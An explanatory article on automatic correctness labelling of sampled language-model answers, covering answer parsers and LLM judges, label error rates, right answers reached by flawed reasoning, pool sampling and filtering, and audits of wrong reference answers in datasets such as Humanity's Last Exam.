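# Automatic correctness labelling of sampled model responses with answer parsers and LLM judges

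## What a correctness label records

Automatic correctness labelling means marking language models' answers right or wrong by machine, so that the marks can serve as training data. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so it can give many different answers to the same question. Developers put a question with a known answer to a model dozens of times, have a program or another model mark every attempt, and train on the results. No person has to read the attempts, so it is practical to label hundreds of thousands of them. The method first became common in school mathematics, where answers are short and easy to compare, and has since spread to university science and other subjects with checkable answers.

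A response is one complete answer a model gives to a question (the prompt), including any reasoning the model wrote. All the responses to one prompt make up a pool. Each prompt is stored with a reference answer, which the labelling process treats as correct. The process then gives each response a correctness label, either correct or incorrect.

### One problem, four responses

Take the prompt "What is 15% of 80?", with the reference answer 12, and suppose a developer samples four responses to it.

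| Working | Final answer as written | Extracted answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 × 0.15 = 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| A tenth of 80 is 8, half of that is 4, and 8 + 4 = 12 | twelve | none | 0 |
| 80 × 1.5 = 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 80 × 0.2 = 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

A parser is a program that finds the final answer in a response and converts it into a form that can be compared. The one used on these four responses recognizes only digits, so it extracts nothing from "twelve". Fixed rules then determine whether each extracted answer is equivalent to 12. The parser and the rules together form a rule-based checker.

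The response that ended in "twelve" was correct, but a limitation of the parser caused it to be marked wrong. The response that multiplied by 0.2 was marked correct, although 80 × 0.2 is 16, not 12. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives it as an example of a right answer from wrong reasoning. A developer who wants "twelve" to be marked correct can replace the checker with a judge, a language model that decides whether a response is correct, with or without a reference answer. Some developers fine-tune a judge, usually a small one, only to compare responses with reference answers. This kind of judge is called a trained verifier.

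Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, write the label as a formula. In lightly adapted notation, for a prompt x and a response y,

ℓ(x, y) = 1 if e(y) is equivalent to r(x), and 0 otherwise,

where e(y) is the answer that the parser extracts and r(x) is the reference answer. "Equivalent" means whatever the checker's rules make it mean. Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving*, counted two numeric answers as equal if they differed by at most 0.001, but demanded an exact match on multiple-choice questions. Everything in the response before its final answer drops out of the formula.

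### From labels to a reward model

The method goes back to OpenAI's work on grade-school math problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Cobbe and colleagues collected 8,500 problems and kept about 7,500 for training. They briefly fine-tuned a model on these, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model on the roughly 750,000 labelled solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, the second scored them, and the top-scoring one became the answer. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. However, in a test with a smaller model, accuracy fell once there were more than about 400 candidates to choose from, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the risk of finding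 incorrect solutions that the second model scored highly.

They called the second model a verifier. It is now more commonly called an outcome reward model, meaning a model that learns from correctness labels to score a whole response. (A trained verifier in the sense above instead compares a response with a reference answer.) *V-STaR* (2024) describes the training data as triples of problem, solution and binary label, and the model is trained by ordinary two-way classification. If the model gives a response the score s, between 0 and 1, the usual penalty is −log s when the label is 1 and −log(1 − s) when it is 0. The model learns to predict the label, including any errors in it, so on the percentage problem training raises the score of the response that multiplied by 0.2 and lowers the score of the one that ended in "twelve".

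Developers can also skip the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, known as the policy, writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of responses that received higher rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the variant in which a programmatic check replaces the learned reward model, so the label itself is the reward. This requires a reference answer for every training prompt, and the reward is all or nothing. An outcome reward model needs reference answers only during its own training. Afterwards it can give graded scores to responses on questions without reference answers, but it adds its own mistakes to those already in the labels. Duo and colleagues used one label both ways. They first trained a model to tell correct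 solutions from incorrect ones, then used the label directly to reward the same model for its own solutions.

### What the label gets mistaken for

Reward models for chat assistants have usually learned from human preferences, where a person reads two responses and picks the better one. A correctness label applies to a single response. Most readers would prefer the solution that multiplied by 0.15 to the one that multiplied by 0.2, but both get the same label. Two wrong responses both get a 0, even though a person comparing them would still pick one as better.

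An outcome label is a single mark for the whole response, not a score for each reasoning step. A process reward model does score each step, so it should mark down the error "80 × 0.2 = 12". If training software copies the outcome label onto every step, the copies add no information about the steps.

The label also doesn't establish whether an answer is true, because it records only whether the answer agrees with a stored reference, which can be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical.

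### Counting the errors

Suppose a checker labels 1,000 responses, and careful reading later establishes which final answers were really right.

| | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Incorrect responses | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

The base rate, p, is the share of responses that are actually correct, here 400 of 1,000, or 0.40. The false positive rate, a, is the share of incorrect responses that the checker labels correct, 30 of 600, or 0.05. The false negative rate, b, is the share of correct responses that it labels incorrect, 40 of 400, or 0.10. Precision is the share of responses labelled correct that are actually correct, 360 of 390, or about 0.92. Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker labels correct, 360 of 400, or 0.90. It always equals 1 − b.

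The false positive rate a is the share of incorrect responses that receive a positive label. Someone training on the positive labels cares instead about the share of those labels that are wrong. Here a is 5%, but 30 of the 390 positive labels are wrong, nearly 8%.

All of this depends on a decision about what belongs in the top row. Gupta and Joshi note that the intended target is usually the correctness of the final answer, and that this is a choice. They point out that for a developer who wants valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive, which is how Cobbe and colleagues used the phrase. If the target is the final answer, the response that multiplied by 0.2 is correct and so is its label, and the quality of its reasoning has to be measured separately.

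### Awkward cases

Faulty reasoning reaches right answers by more routes than cancelling arithmetic slips. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had annotators sort such solutions from a small model into six kinds:

- generalising from a few cases, such as testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring a rule for all n
- errors that the question happens to hide, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|
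- skipped preconditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero (the commonest kind in their sample)
- unproven assumptions that turn out to hold, such as taking a triangle to be equilateral
- numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4
- "miracle steps", where the right expression follows confused working with no derivation at all

All of these are labelled 1. Miracle steps look a lot like the model recalling the answer from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without working through the problem, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds. They treat this only as a correlation.

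A guess can be labelled correct without any reasoning behind it. On a question with four options, about 25 of 100 blind guesses would get a label of 1. The problem is worse on true/false questions. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that, among outputs of the model Gemma with a fault in either the choice or the reasoning, about 96% had guessed the choice correctly. On multiple-choice questions, a slightly wrong calculation can also lead to the correct option if that option is the nearest. Open numeric answers mostly avoid these problems. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries.

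Whether a rounded answer is marked correct depends on the tolerance. Under the 0.001 rule of Jie and colleagues, 0.333 passes for one third and 0.33 fails. The same rule would accept 0.0009 for a probability of 0.0004, which is more than double the right value. A relative tolerance, proportional to the size of the answer, avoids this problem but can accept wrong integers when the answer is large. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested a checker that rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. Accepting such an answer may be harmless for a length in metres, but it is plainly wrong for a counting problem.

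A partly complete answer gets no partial credit. If the reference is "2 and −2" and the response gives only 2, a strict checker scores it 0. Human examiners can give partial credit. One student script in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reached the correct final area but skipped justifications that the marking scheme required, and the expert gave it 9 points out of 14. A correctness label would have given it full marks, as the language model judge did.

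A response that hits the length limit before stating an answer usually gets a 0, however sound its working, because the parser finds no answer. Once stored, this 0 can't be distinguished from one given for a wrong answer. Some training set-ups leave such responses out instead of labelling them. Checker crashes raise the same problem. *Where the Verifier Fails* counts them separately. One of its checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of inputs, while a simpler string comparison always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected 4.8%.

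### How often a right answer hides faulty reasoning

Published estimates of how many right answers come with flawed reasoning range from about 1% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from which models and problems the researchers chose and how serious a flaw had to be for them to count it.

| Study | Responses | Who checked the reasoning | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Olympiad problems, models of early 2025 | Human experts | 86–100% |
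| Advani | Maths, science and general questions, small models | Three language models | 50–69% |
| Mang and colleagues | 32 selected maths questions, leading models of 2025 | Human experts and a language model | 14–48% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 79 hard physics questions, leading models of 2026 | Physicists and language models | 16%, or 1% counting only errors that undermine the answer |

The top row comes from *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), in which former olympiad medallists and people with doctoral training graded solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek's model got 63% of the answers right, but none of those solutions was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini did best on this measure, with 14% of its right answers backed by a fully correct solution. This is close to a worst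 case, because olympiad problems ask for proofs and the final answer is often something like f(x) = kx, which a model can find by trying simple forms.

Advani tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and counted a solution as flawed when its average step score fell below 0.8. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, so the figure includes minor slips as well as real failures. Mang and colleagues deliberately used questions that a weaker model had solved at least once, but only by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 still used unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 answers, and o4-mini did in 12 of 25.

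Two other figures are easy to misquote. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16.98% of responses to university-level problems had a right answer and a flawed derivation. That is a share of all responses, including those with wrong answers, and they apparently came from a set that the team had filtered for cases where an automatic checker kept changing its verdict. *GRACE* (2026) found that 49.5% of responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. That is a share of the flawed responses, so it does not imply that half of all right answers have flawed reasoning.

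The physics study is the best guide to current models. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, of which 154 had the right final answer. About one in six of those (24) contained a false step. But 8 of the errors were in an exploratory branch or were corrected later, 7 concerned side remarks, and 7 were slips too small to change the result. Only 2 solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model was asked whether a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. It argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", which is also true of the frequency. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers knew the right answers, which may have made them lenient. Still, for strong models on questions that are hard to guess, a right answer looks like decent evidence of a mostly sound argument. It is weak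 evidence for small models, or for proof problems with guessable answers.

Even sound written reasoning may have little to do with how the model got its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks with rewards based only on its answers, and measured how much its answer changed when they cut the reasoning short. On 19 of the tasks, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning during training.

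Researchers also label reasoning when they evaluate models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a measure, CoT-Pass@K, that credits a right answer only if the reasoning is also right. But it relies on a language model to check the reasoning several times, and reports a range of results depending on whether one, most or all of the checks must pass. People also have trouble judging reasoning. In the physics study, the human reviewers and an independent panel of language models agreed on the final answer in 95.6% of solutions, but on whether the reasoning contained an error in only 79.3%. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one about half the time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, avoid such disputes by having models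 write proofs in a small formal language that a program can check line by line. This works for logic puzzles but excludes nearly everything that people ask in ordinary prose.

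## Sampling many responses per prompt

Before labelling, a developer has to sample the responses. They choose how many to sample for each prompt, which models and settings to use, and then which prompts and responses to keep. These choices determine which mistakes appear in a reward model's training data, and how many prompts have both correct and incorrect responses to compare.

### The AceMath pool

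*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA researchers built the training data for a mathematics reward model. Newer models now outperform the ones they used, but the paper covers every step of the process.

They started with about 350,000 problems and used answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the reference. They then sampled four responses to each problem from each of 14 models, which gave 56 responses per problem and about 19.6 million in total. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B, an older general chat model, to Qwen2.5 72B, and some were specialized for mathematics. A rule-based checker labelled every response.

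Liu and colleagues kept six responses per problem, chosen partly by the scores of an existing reward model, and balanced correct responses against incorrect ones. They dropped any problem whose responses all had the same label. A problem with 55 correct responses and one incorrect response could not contribute three of each, and the final set allows uneven splits.

One-sided pools were useless to them because of how their reward model learned. Instead of classifying responses one at a time, it compared pairs of responses to the same problem. If the correct response has the score s⁺ and the incorrect one s⁻, the penalty is

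−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as the correct response pulls ahead. Six responses with k correct ones give k(6 − k) such pairs: nine for an even split, five for a split of one and five, and none if all six have the same label. A classifier can still learn from a one-sided pool, since it penalises each response separately. In Liu and colleagues' test, though, it did slightly worse. When a 72-billion-parameter reward model picked one answer out of eight, it was right 69.5% of the time after training on comparisons and 68.7% after training as a classifier.

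Liu and colleagues also generated short responses to 2,000 multiple-choice problems by first showing a model a few short worked examples. Developers often do this when testing models on multiple-choice exams, and the models then give similarly short answers. A reward model trained only on long solutions might score these answers badly because of their style. They also had their AceMath models answer 30,000 problems, because the reward model would mainly be used to score those models' responses. The final set had 356,000 problems with six responses each, or about 2.1 million responses, roughly a tenth of the number they had sampled.

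### How difficulty decides the mix

Suppose a model has the chance q of solving a particular problem on any one try. If it makes n independent tries, they are all correct with probability qⁿ and all incorrect with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed pool is therefore

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of solving the problem | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
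| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

Very easy and very hard problems are equally unlikely to produce a mix of correct and incorrect responses. Suppose a model solves 300 problems 50% of the time, 400 problems 99% of the time and 300 problems 1% of the time. With eight responses per problem, about 350 of the 1,000 problems will have mixed results, and about 300 of those will be ones the model solves half the time. With 64 responses per problem, about 630 will have mixed results. Sampling eight times as much gives less than twice as many usable problems, so finding problems of the right difficulty is often more efficient than sampling more.

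Many standard test sets are now too easy to produce a mix of correct and incorrect responses for most problems. *ReasonOps* (2026) collected responses from 12 models on six benchmarks. The share of correct responses was 94.6% on MATH-500 (competition problems) and 33.5% on LiveCodeBench (programming problems). If all problems in a set were equally hard, sampling eight responses per problem at these rates would give both correct and incorrect responses for 36% of the MATH-500 problems and 96% of the LiveCodeBench problems. These figures are upper limits, because real sets contain some problems that nearly every model solves and some that hardly any model does.

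Extra sampling helps with hard problems, but a stronger model can solve in a few attempts some problems that weaker models fail to solve in dozens. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions. Five leading models and their predecessors made one attempt each, and 41 questions had no correct response. After three of the models had made 20 attempts each, 16 still had none. Two models that reason for longer then made three attempts each, which left only 2 questions without a correct response.

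A developer can also save effort by drawing extra samples only for the questions that need them. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a check on stored answers that starts with one response per question from the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The 20% of questions where that response didn't match the stored answer got four more tries, and those still unmatched got another 16. This averages at most five responses per question, compared with 21 if every question had gone through all three stages. But the check was lenient, because a single match was enough to accept a question. On a question with four options, at least one of 21 random guesses would match the stored answer 99.8% of the time, whether or not that answer was right.

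### Which prompts to keep

Dropping one-sided pools is the mildest filter in common use, although it concentrates labelling errors in the pools that remain. Several teams filter more strictly. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses to each candidate prompt for reinforcement learning and kept only prompts with two to five correct responses. They reasoned that the model couldn't yet learn from prompts with fewer correct responses and had little left to learn from prompts with more.

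*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar rule to a newer model, requiring at least two correct and at least two incorrect responses out of four or more. One mislabelled response therefore can't make a one-sided pool pass as mixed. With only four responses, however, the rule is very wasteful. A pool passes only if exactly two are correct, so even a problem that the model solves half the time fails 62.5% of the time. With eight responses, the same problem fails only 7% of the time.

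Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 32 responses per prompt and dropped prompts with less than 10% or more than 90% correct, leaving those with 4 to 28 correct responses. They wanted to exclude prompts that were too easy and right answers that came from lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. The lower limit removes prompts where a model got the right answer by luck only once or twice. It does little to filter out lucky guesses on four-option questions, where blind guessing would give about eight correct responses out of 32.

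Filtering by one model's results also skews the prompts that remain. Yang and colleagues worried that dropping pools whose responses were all correct or all incorrect would make their reward model's data too simple, so they added responses from intermediate versions of their model and from models of other sizes. A larger model may solve a problem that the main model always gets wrong, and a smaller one may make mistakes on a problem that the main model always gets right, so these problems can stay in the set.

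### Which models should write the responses

A single model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads a problem, it may misread it the same way in most of its 64 responses, so a reward model trained on them gets many examples of one kind of error. Liu and colleagues said they used 14 models for this reason, to get different styles of reasoning and different kinds of mistakes. Mixing models also makes it more likely that at least one response is correct. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of all the systems on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks.

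When a prompt's responses come from several models, a reward model may learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of whether it is correct. Suppose one model solves a problem 95% of the time and another solves it 5% of the time, and each contributes four responses. In about two thirds of such pools, every response from the strong model is correct and every response from the weak one is wrong. A reward model could then get every comparison in these pools right by learning the strong model's style. These pools already contain equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, so balancing the labels across the pool doesn't prevent this. Balancing them within each model's responses as well would help.

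Frick and colleagues avoided the problem by taking all 32 responses in a pool from one model. The correct and incorrect responses are then similar in style, and the mistakes are ones the model actually makes. This is also closer to how developers use reward models, which usually compare responses from a single model, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of several answers.

The Preference Proxy Evaluations set is for testing reward models, not training them. It draws on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. For each benchmark, up to 500 prompts were sampled for each of four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. The pools were then filtered and up to 128 prompts kept per model, giving 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses in total. On average, the best reward model separated correct from incorrect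 responses with a score of 0.71 for Llama 3 8B and 0.65 for GPT-4o mini, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Testing on only one model's responses would have given a misleading picture of how the reward model would do on the other's.

Two newer designs also sample from the model they will later score. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a small scoring component trained on 16 responses to each of about 7,300 mathematics questions, sampled the same way as when the model is in use. The reward model in Li and Zhu's *HSRM* (2026) takes as input the internal activations of the model that writes the response, so text from another model would be useless to it. Li and Zhu sampled 64 responses per training problem from each model they studied.

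Sampled responses that match the policy at first may stop matching it as training changes the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a related result in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of incorrect responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. A reward model trained on responses from an early version of a policy could similarly miss errors in later versions' responses, which is a good reason to add those responses as they become available.

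For training, sampling from a mix of models that includes the target model seems safest, and Liu and colleagues did this. On a test with responses from eight models, their 72-billion-parameter reward model beat Yang and colleagues' by about one point. This doesn't prove that the mix helped, because the two reward models also differed in their starting models and training problems.

### Temperature

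A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Before sampling, the software adjusts these probabilities using a setting called temperature, written T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 96% and 4%, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 99% and 1%. At temperatures close to zero, the model produces nearly the same response every time, so sampling 64 responses gives little more information than sampling one.

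*Turing LLM Post-Training* and *Aryabhata 2* both use a temperature of 1.0. A higher temperature gives more varied responses but adds mistakes that the model would rarely make at the temperature people normally use. Yang and colleagues sampled at several temperatures when collecting solutions that use a Python interpreter, and took more samples for particularly hard problems.

The prompt, like temperature, can affect how much responses vary. Frick and colleagues found that some models wrote almost identical programs each time for one of their benchmarks. They changed the prompt to ask for comments explaining each part of the code, which made the responses longer and more varied.

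### Responses that run out of room

The harm from labelling unfinished responses incorrect depends on why they ran long. The company Prime Intellect limited responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 12,000 tokens. According to its *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025), fewer than 5% reached the limit, and most of those were wrong because the model had started repeating itself, so labelling them incorrect would have caused few errors.

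With a tighter length limit, more of the unfinished responses will be sound partial solutions to hard problems. Labelling them incorrect then trains a reward model to give long reasoning lower scores. That may be acceptable if the same limit applies in deployment, since a response without an answer is not useful. If the limit will be higher in deployment, the label is misleading.

Some teams run the checker on unfinished responses just as they do on finished ones. In the experiments in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the checker looks for an answer in the last 300 characters of every response. A response that is cut off can still earn a reward if it states the right answer just before the cut, but it gets nothing if it states the answer earlier and then spends a page double-checking.

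Gupta and Joshi report that leaving unfinished responses out of training helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long, and that penalising them acts like random noise in the rewards. A developer who records whether each response is unfinished, separately from its correctness label, can decide later whether to exclude or penalise the unfinished ones.

### How large the pools are

| Set | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Written by | Purpose |
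|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 356,000 | 6 | 14 models and AceMath's own | Training a reward model |
| Yang and colleagues | 618,000 | 6 | Versions of Qwen2.5-Math and models of other sizes | Training a reward model |
| Frick and colleagues | 2,555 | 32 | Four models, one per pool | Testing reward models |
| Prime Intellect | About 1.4 million | About 1.5 on average | DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning on correct responses |

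The total number of responses is a poor measure of how useful a set is for training a reward model. Yang and colleagues' set has about 3.7 million responses to 361,000 English problems and 257,000 Chinese ones. SYNTHETIC-1 has 2 million responses to mathematics, programming and science questions, but few per question. About 900,000 passed as correct and went into a fine-tuning set. To get comparisons, Prime Intellect needed prompts with one response that passed and one that clearly failed, and found only 11,500 such pairs. A single problem in Frick and colleagues' set with 16 correct and 16 incorrect responses yields 256 pairs, although these are far less varied than pairs from 256 different problems.

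The largest recent collections also serve other purposes. *K2-V2* (2025) describes more than 250 million distinct mathematics problems with solutions from two open models. The developers used this data to teach a model to reason at length before its final stages of training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an even larger collection, built by using a language model to extract problems from web documents. About 685 million problems remained at one stage of the filtering. The developers generated eight solutions per problem and filtered them by majority vote, with a threshold of one half. Majority voting uses the most common answer in place of a stored reference answer, so it also accepts any wrong answer that most of the solutions share.

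## Reference answers and their errors

When a reference answer is wrong, every correct response is labelled 0 and every response that makes the same mistake as the reference is labelled 1. Responses with other wrong answers are still correctly labelled 0. If no response repeats the reference's mistake, all the labels are 0, and a developer who drops pools whose labels are all the same loses only that question. If a few responses do repeat it, the pool appears to contain both successes and failures, so the developer keeps it, and a reward model trained on it learns to score the mistake above the right answer.

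### Where reference answers come from

Most reference answers in mathematics began as material for students and contestants. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) merged three public collections with about 643,000 problems in total. About 277,000 came from Chinese school exams, 151,000 from olympiad-level contests and 30,000 from a web forum for contest mathematics. A language model wrote another 153,000. The largest collection, NuminaMath, has worked solutions but no separate answers, so the team took the contents of the formatting command that draws a box around a final result, and discarded any solution without exactly one box. Web material also introduced other errors, such as two problems whose stored "solution" was a notice that there was no solution to extract an answer from.

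Errors in these sources spread because developers build new training sets largely out of old ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced more than 99% of 1.45 million training questions to 20 original sources. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) covers 16 open training sets with 1.67 million questions, of which 1.20 million are distinct. If two sets store conflicting answers to the same question, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete, but comparing the sets can't reveal a wrong answer that both copied.

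A developer who distrusts the stored answers can have a stronger model write new ones, as NVIDIA's researchers did with GPT-4o mini for AceMath. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more selective version for NuminaMath. An existing reward model scored newly written solutions, and those above a threshold supplied reference answers for 452,000 of the 860,000 problems. The risk is that if the old reward model gives a wrong answer a high score, that answer becomes the standard for training the next one.

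### How references fail

Some reference answers are wrong. One question in a high-school statistics exam asked for three sampling methods in order, and the official key swapped the first two. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two such errors in the exam's 28 questions. The researchers found them by rereading every question that at most one of their models had answered correctly.

A question with a wrong reference answer is easily mistaken for a difficult one. *RREDCoT* (2026) inspected a training set compiled from other mathematics datasets. Some questions looked easy but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution, and almost all of these had wrong reference answers.

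Other references are right but incomplete. If a question asks for a number whose square is 49 and the reference is 7, a response of −7 is also correct but gets a 0. Some questions have no single right answer because their conditions contradict each other or information is missing. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) presents a test set with 848 flawed questions, and contradictions are the most common flaw, with 300 cases. The set includes flawed questions by design, so these counts don't show how common such flaws are elsewhere.

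A program may also be unable to check responses against a correct reference. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) removed questions with references such as "The limit does not exist" or a perimeter and an area in one string. It kept only questions with whole-number answers, and dropped some of those because their answers were so large that the checker ran out of time. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes every question whose natural answer is a formula or a fraction.

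### What audits have found

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged the question, the reference answer and the worked solution separately. Leading models then attempted each question eight times, which showed where they disagreed with the reference, and the team's own experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections to the questions that looked fixable, and the team settled on final versions of 1,143. The other 689 remained uncertain.

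Fewer than 73% of the references were bad, because some revised questions had faults only in the worked solution, which labelling doesn't use. Among the questions that didn't pass at first, about half of the reference answers were valid, so wrong or unverifiable references made up roughly a third of the exam. In mathematics, 37% of the references for questions that didn't pass at first were wrong. For those in physics and engineering, the experts mostly couldn't determine whether the reference was right.

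One of the wrong reference answers was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was what the expected acceptance rate is when both are the same model. The reference answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that different chip routines give slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 1, and Zhai and colleagues corrected the reference answer.

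GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the text-only questions where the team had changed the question or the reference. But models had helped flag these questions and draft corrections, so the rise is not independent evidence that the new references are right.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar error rate. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, the research group Epoch AI reviewed 350 FrontierMath problems and revised 135 and removed 12, or 42% in total. Few people can check problems this hard, so reference answers for ordinary school mathematics probably have a lower error rate.

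Disagreement between a strong model and a reference can be good evidence that the reference is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded leading models' answers on six physics benchmarks, and 63% of the error cases they audited came from faults in the benchmark. Disagreement from weaker models is much weaker evidence. *Physics* (2025), which presents a benchmark of university problems, reports rederiving 157 of the references that two mid-sized models had both contradicted with the same answer, and confirming errors in only 6, about 4%. An earlier audit by the same team had left fewer errors to find, but the two models had clearly made many of the same mistakes.

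In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) wanted to measure the harm of training on reference answers that were all wrong. Other researchers had already assembled such a set. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to answer questions from the DeepScaleR training set, and kept answers that a checker had marked incorrect. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct.

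They then rechecked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each question, a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong answer with the list, and GPT-5 judged the answers that still didn't match. Zhu and Kang read 100 of the judge's decisions, rewrote its instructions to prevent the errors they found, and repeated this until a fresh sample of 100 had no errors. They removed 16.4% of the set, roughly 2,500 answers. The original reference had omitted a valid answer for 9.0% of the set, and most of the other removed answers were correct but in a form that the first checker couldn't match.

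The 16.4% is a share of the answers labelled incorrect, so it is not the false negative rate b, which is a share of the correct answers. It could be too high because GPT-5 Pro may have listed some invalid answers. Zhu and Kang accepted this because losing a few truly wrong answers did them no harm. It could also be too low, because if the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 answers labelled incorrect would contain 8 or more correct ones only about 1% of the time.

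Zhu and Kang also examined 600 examples from BIRD, a set of plain-language questions paired with database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and a second verified them. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%. Reference queries are much easier to get wrong than the answer to an arithmetic problem.

Big-Math has had no comparable check. Albalak and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify every answer by hand. *TinyV* (2025), a study of the checkers used on Big-Math, found three wrong references while looking for correct responses that a checker had rejected, so three is a poor estimate of the total.

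### Repairing references by trying the questions

Instead of reading every reference answer, developers usually check whether a capable model can reproduce it. The Indian education company PhysicsWallah did this for *Aryabhata 2* after finding wrong and inconsistent answers in its own bank of exam questions. It first removed questions that relied on images, had broken formulas, lacked necessary information or fell outside its subjects, which reduced 1.78 million questions to 1.36 million. GPT-OSS-120B then attempted the questions in the three passes described earlier, and a smaller model judged whether its answers matched the references. A single match was enough to keep a question. The results per 1,000 questions were as follows:

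| Pass | Questions tried | New attempts at each | Accepted | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 16 | 40 | 80 |

PhysicsWallah dropped the 8% left over after the third pass, which reduced the set to 1.25 million questions.

The first pass gives fairly strong support to the references it accepts, at least for questions with open answers, because a solver is unlikely to hit a particular wrong number on its only try. The later passes give much weaker support. If the solver produces the reference answer with probability h on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the question survives all three passes with probability

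1 − (1 − h)²¹.

If the solver gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 5% of attempts, the reference has a 66% chance of being matched at least once in 21 attempts and so surviving, even if the solver is right on the other 95%. Such matches may well occur, because a person writing a key and a model solving the question can make the same mistake. The judge can also let wrong references through by accepting answers that don't match them. If it accepts 2% of non-matching answers, it has about a 35% chance of accepting at least one of 21.

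The same formula applies to hard questions with correct references. If the solver succeeds on 1% of attempts, the question survives only 19% of the time. When the solver rarely matches a reference, the procedure can't determine whether the reference is right or wrong, so it keeps some bad references and discards some of the most valuable questions.

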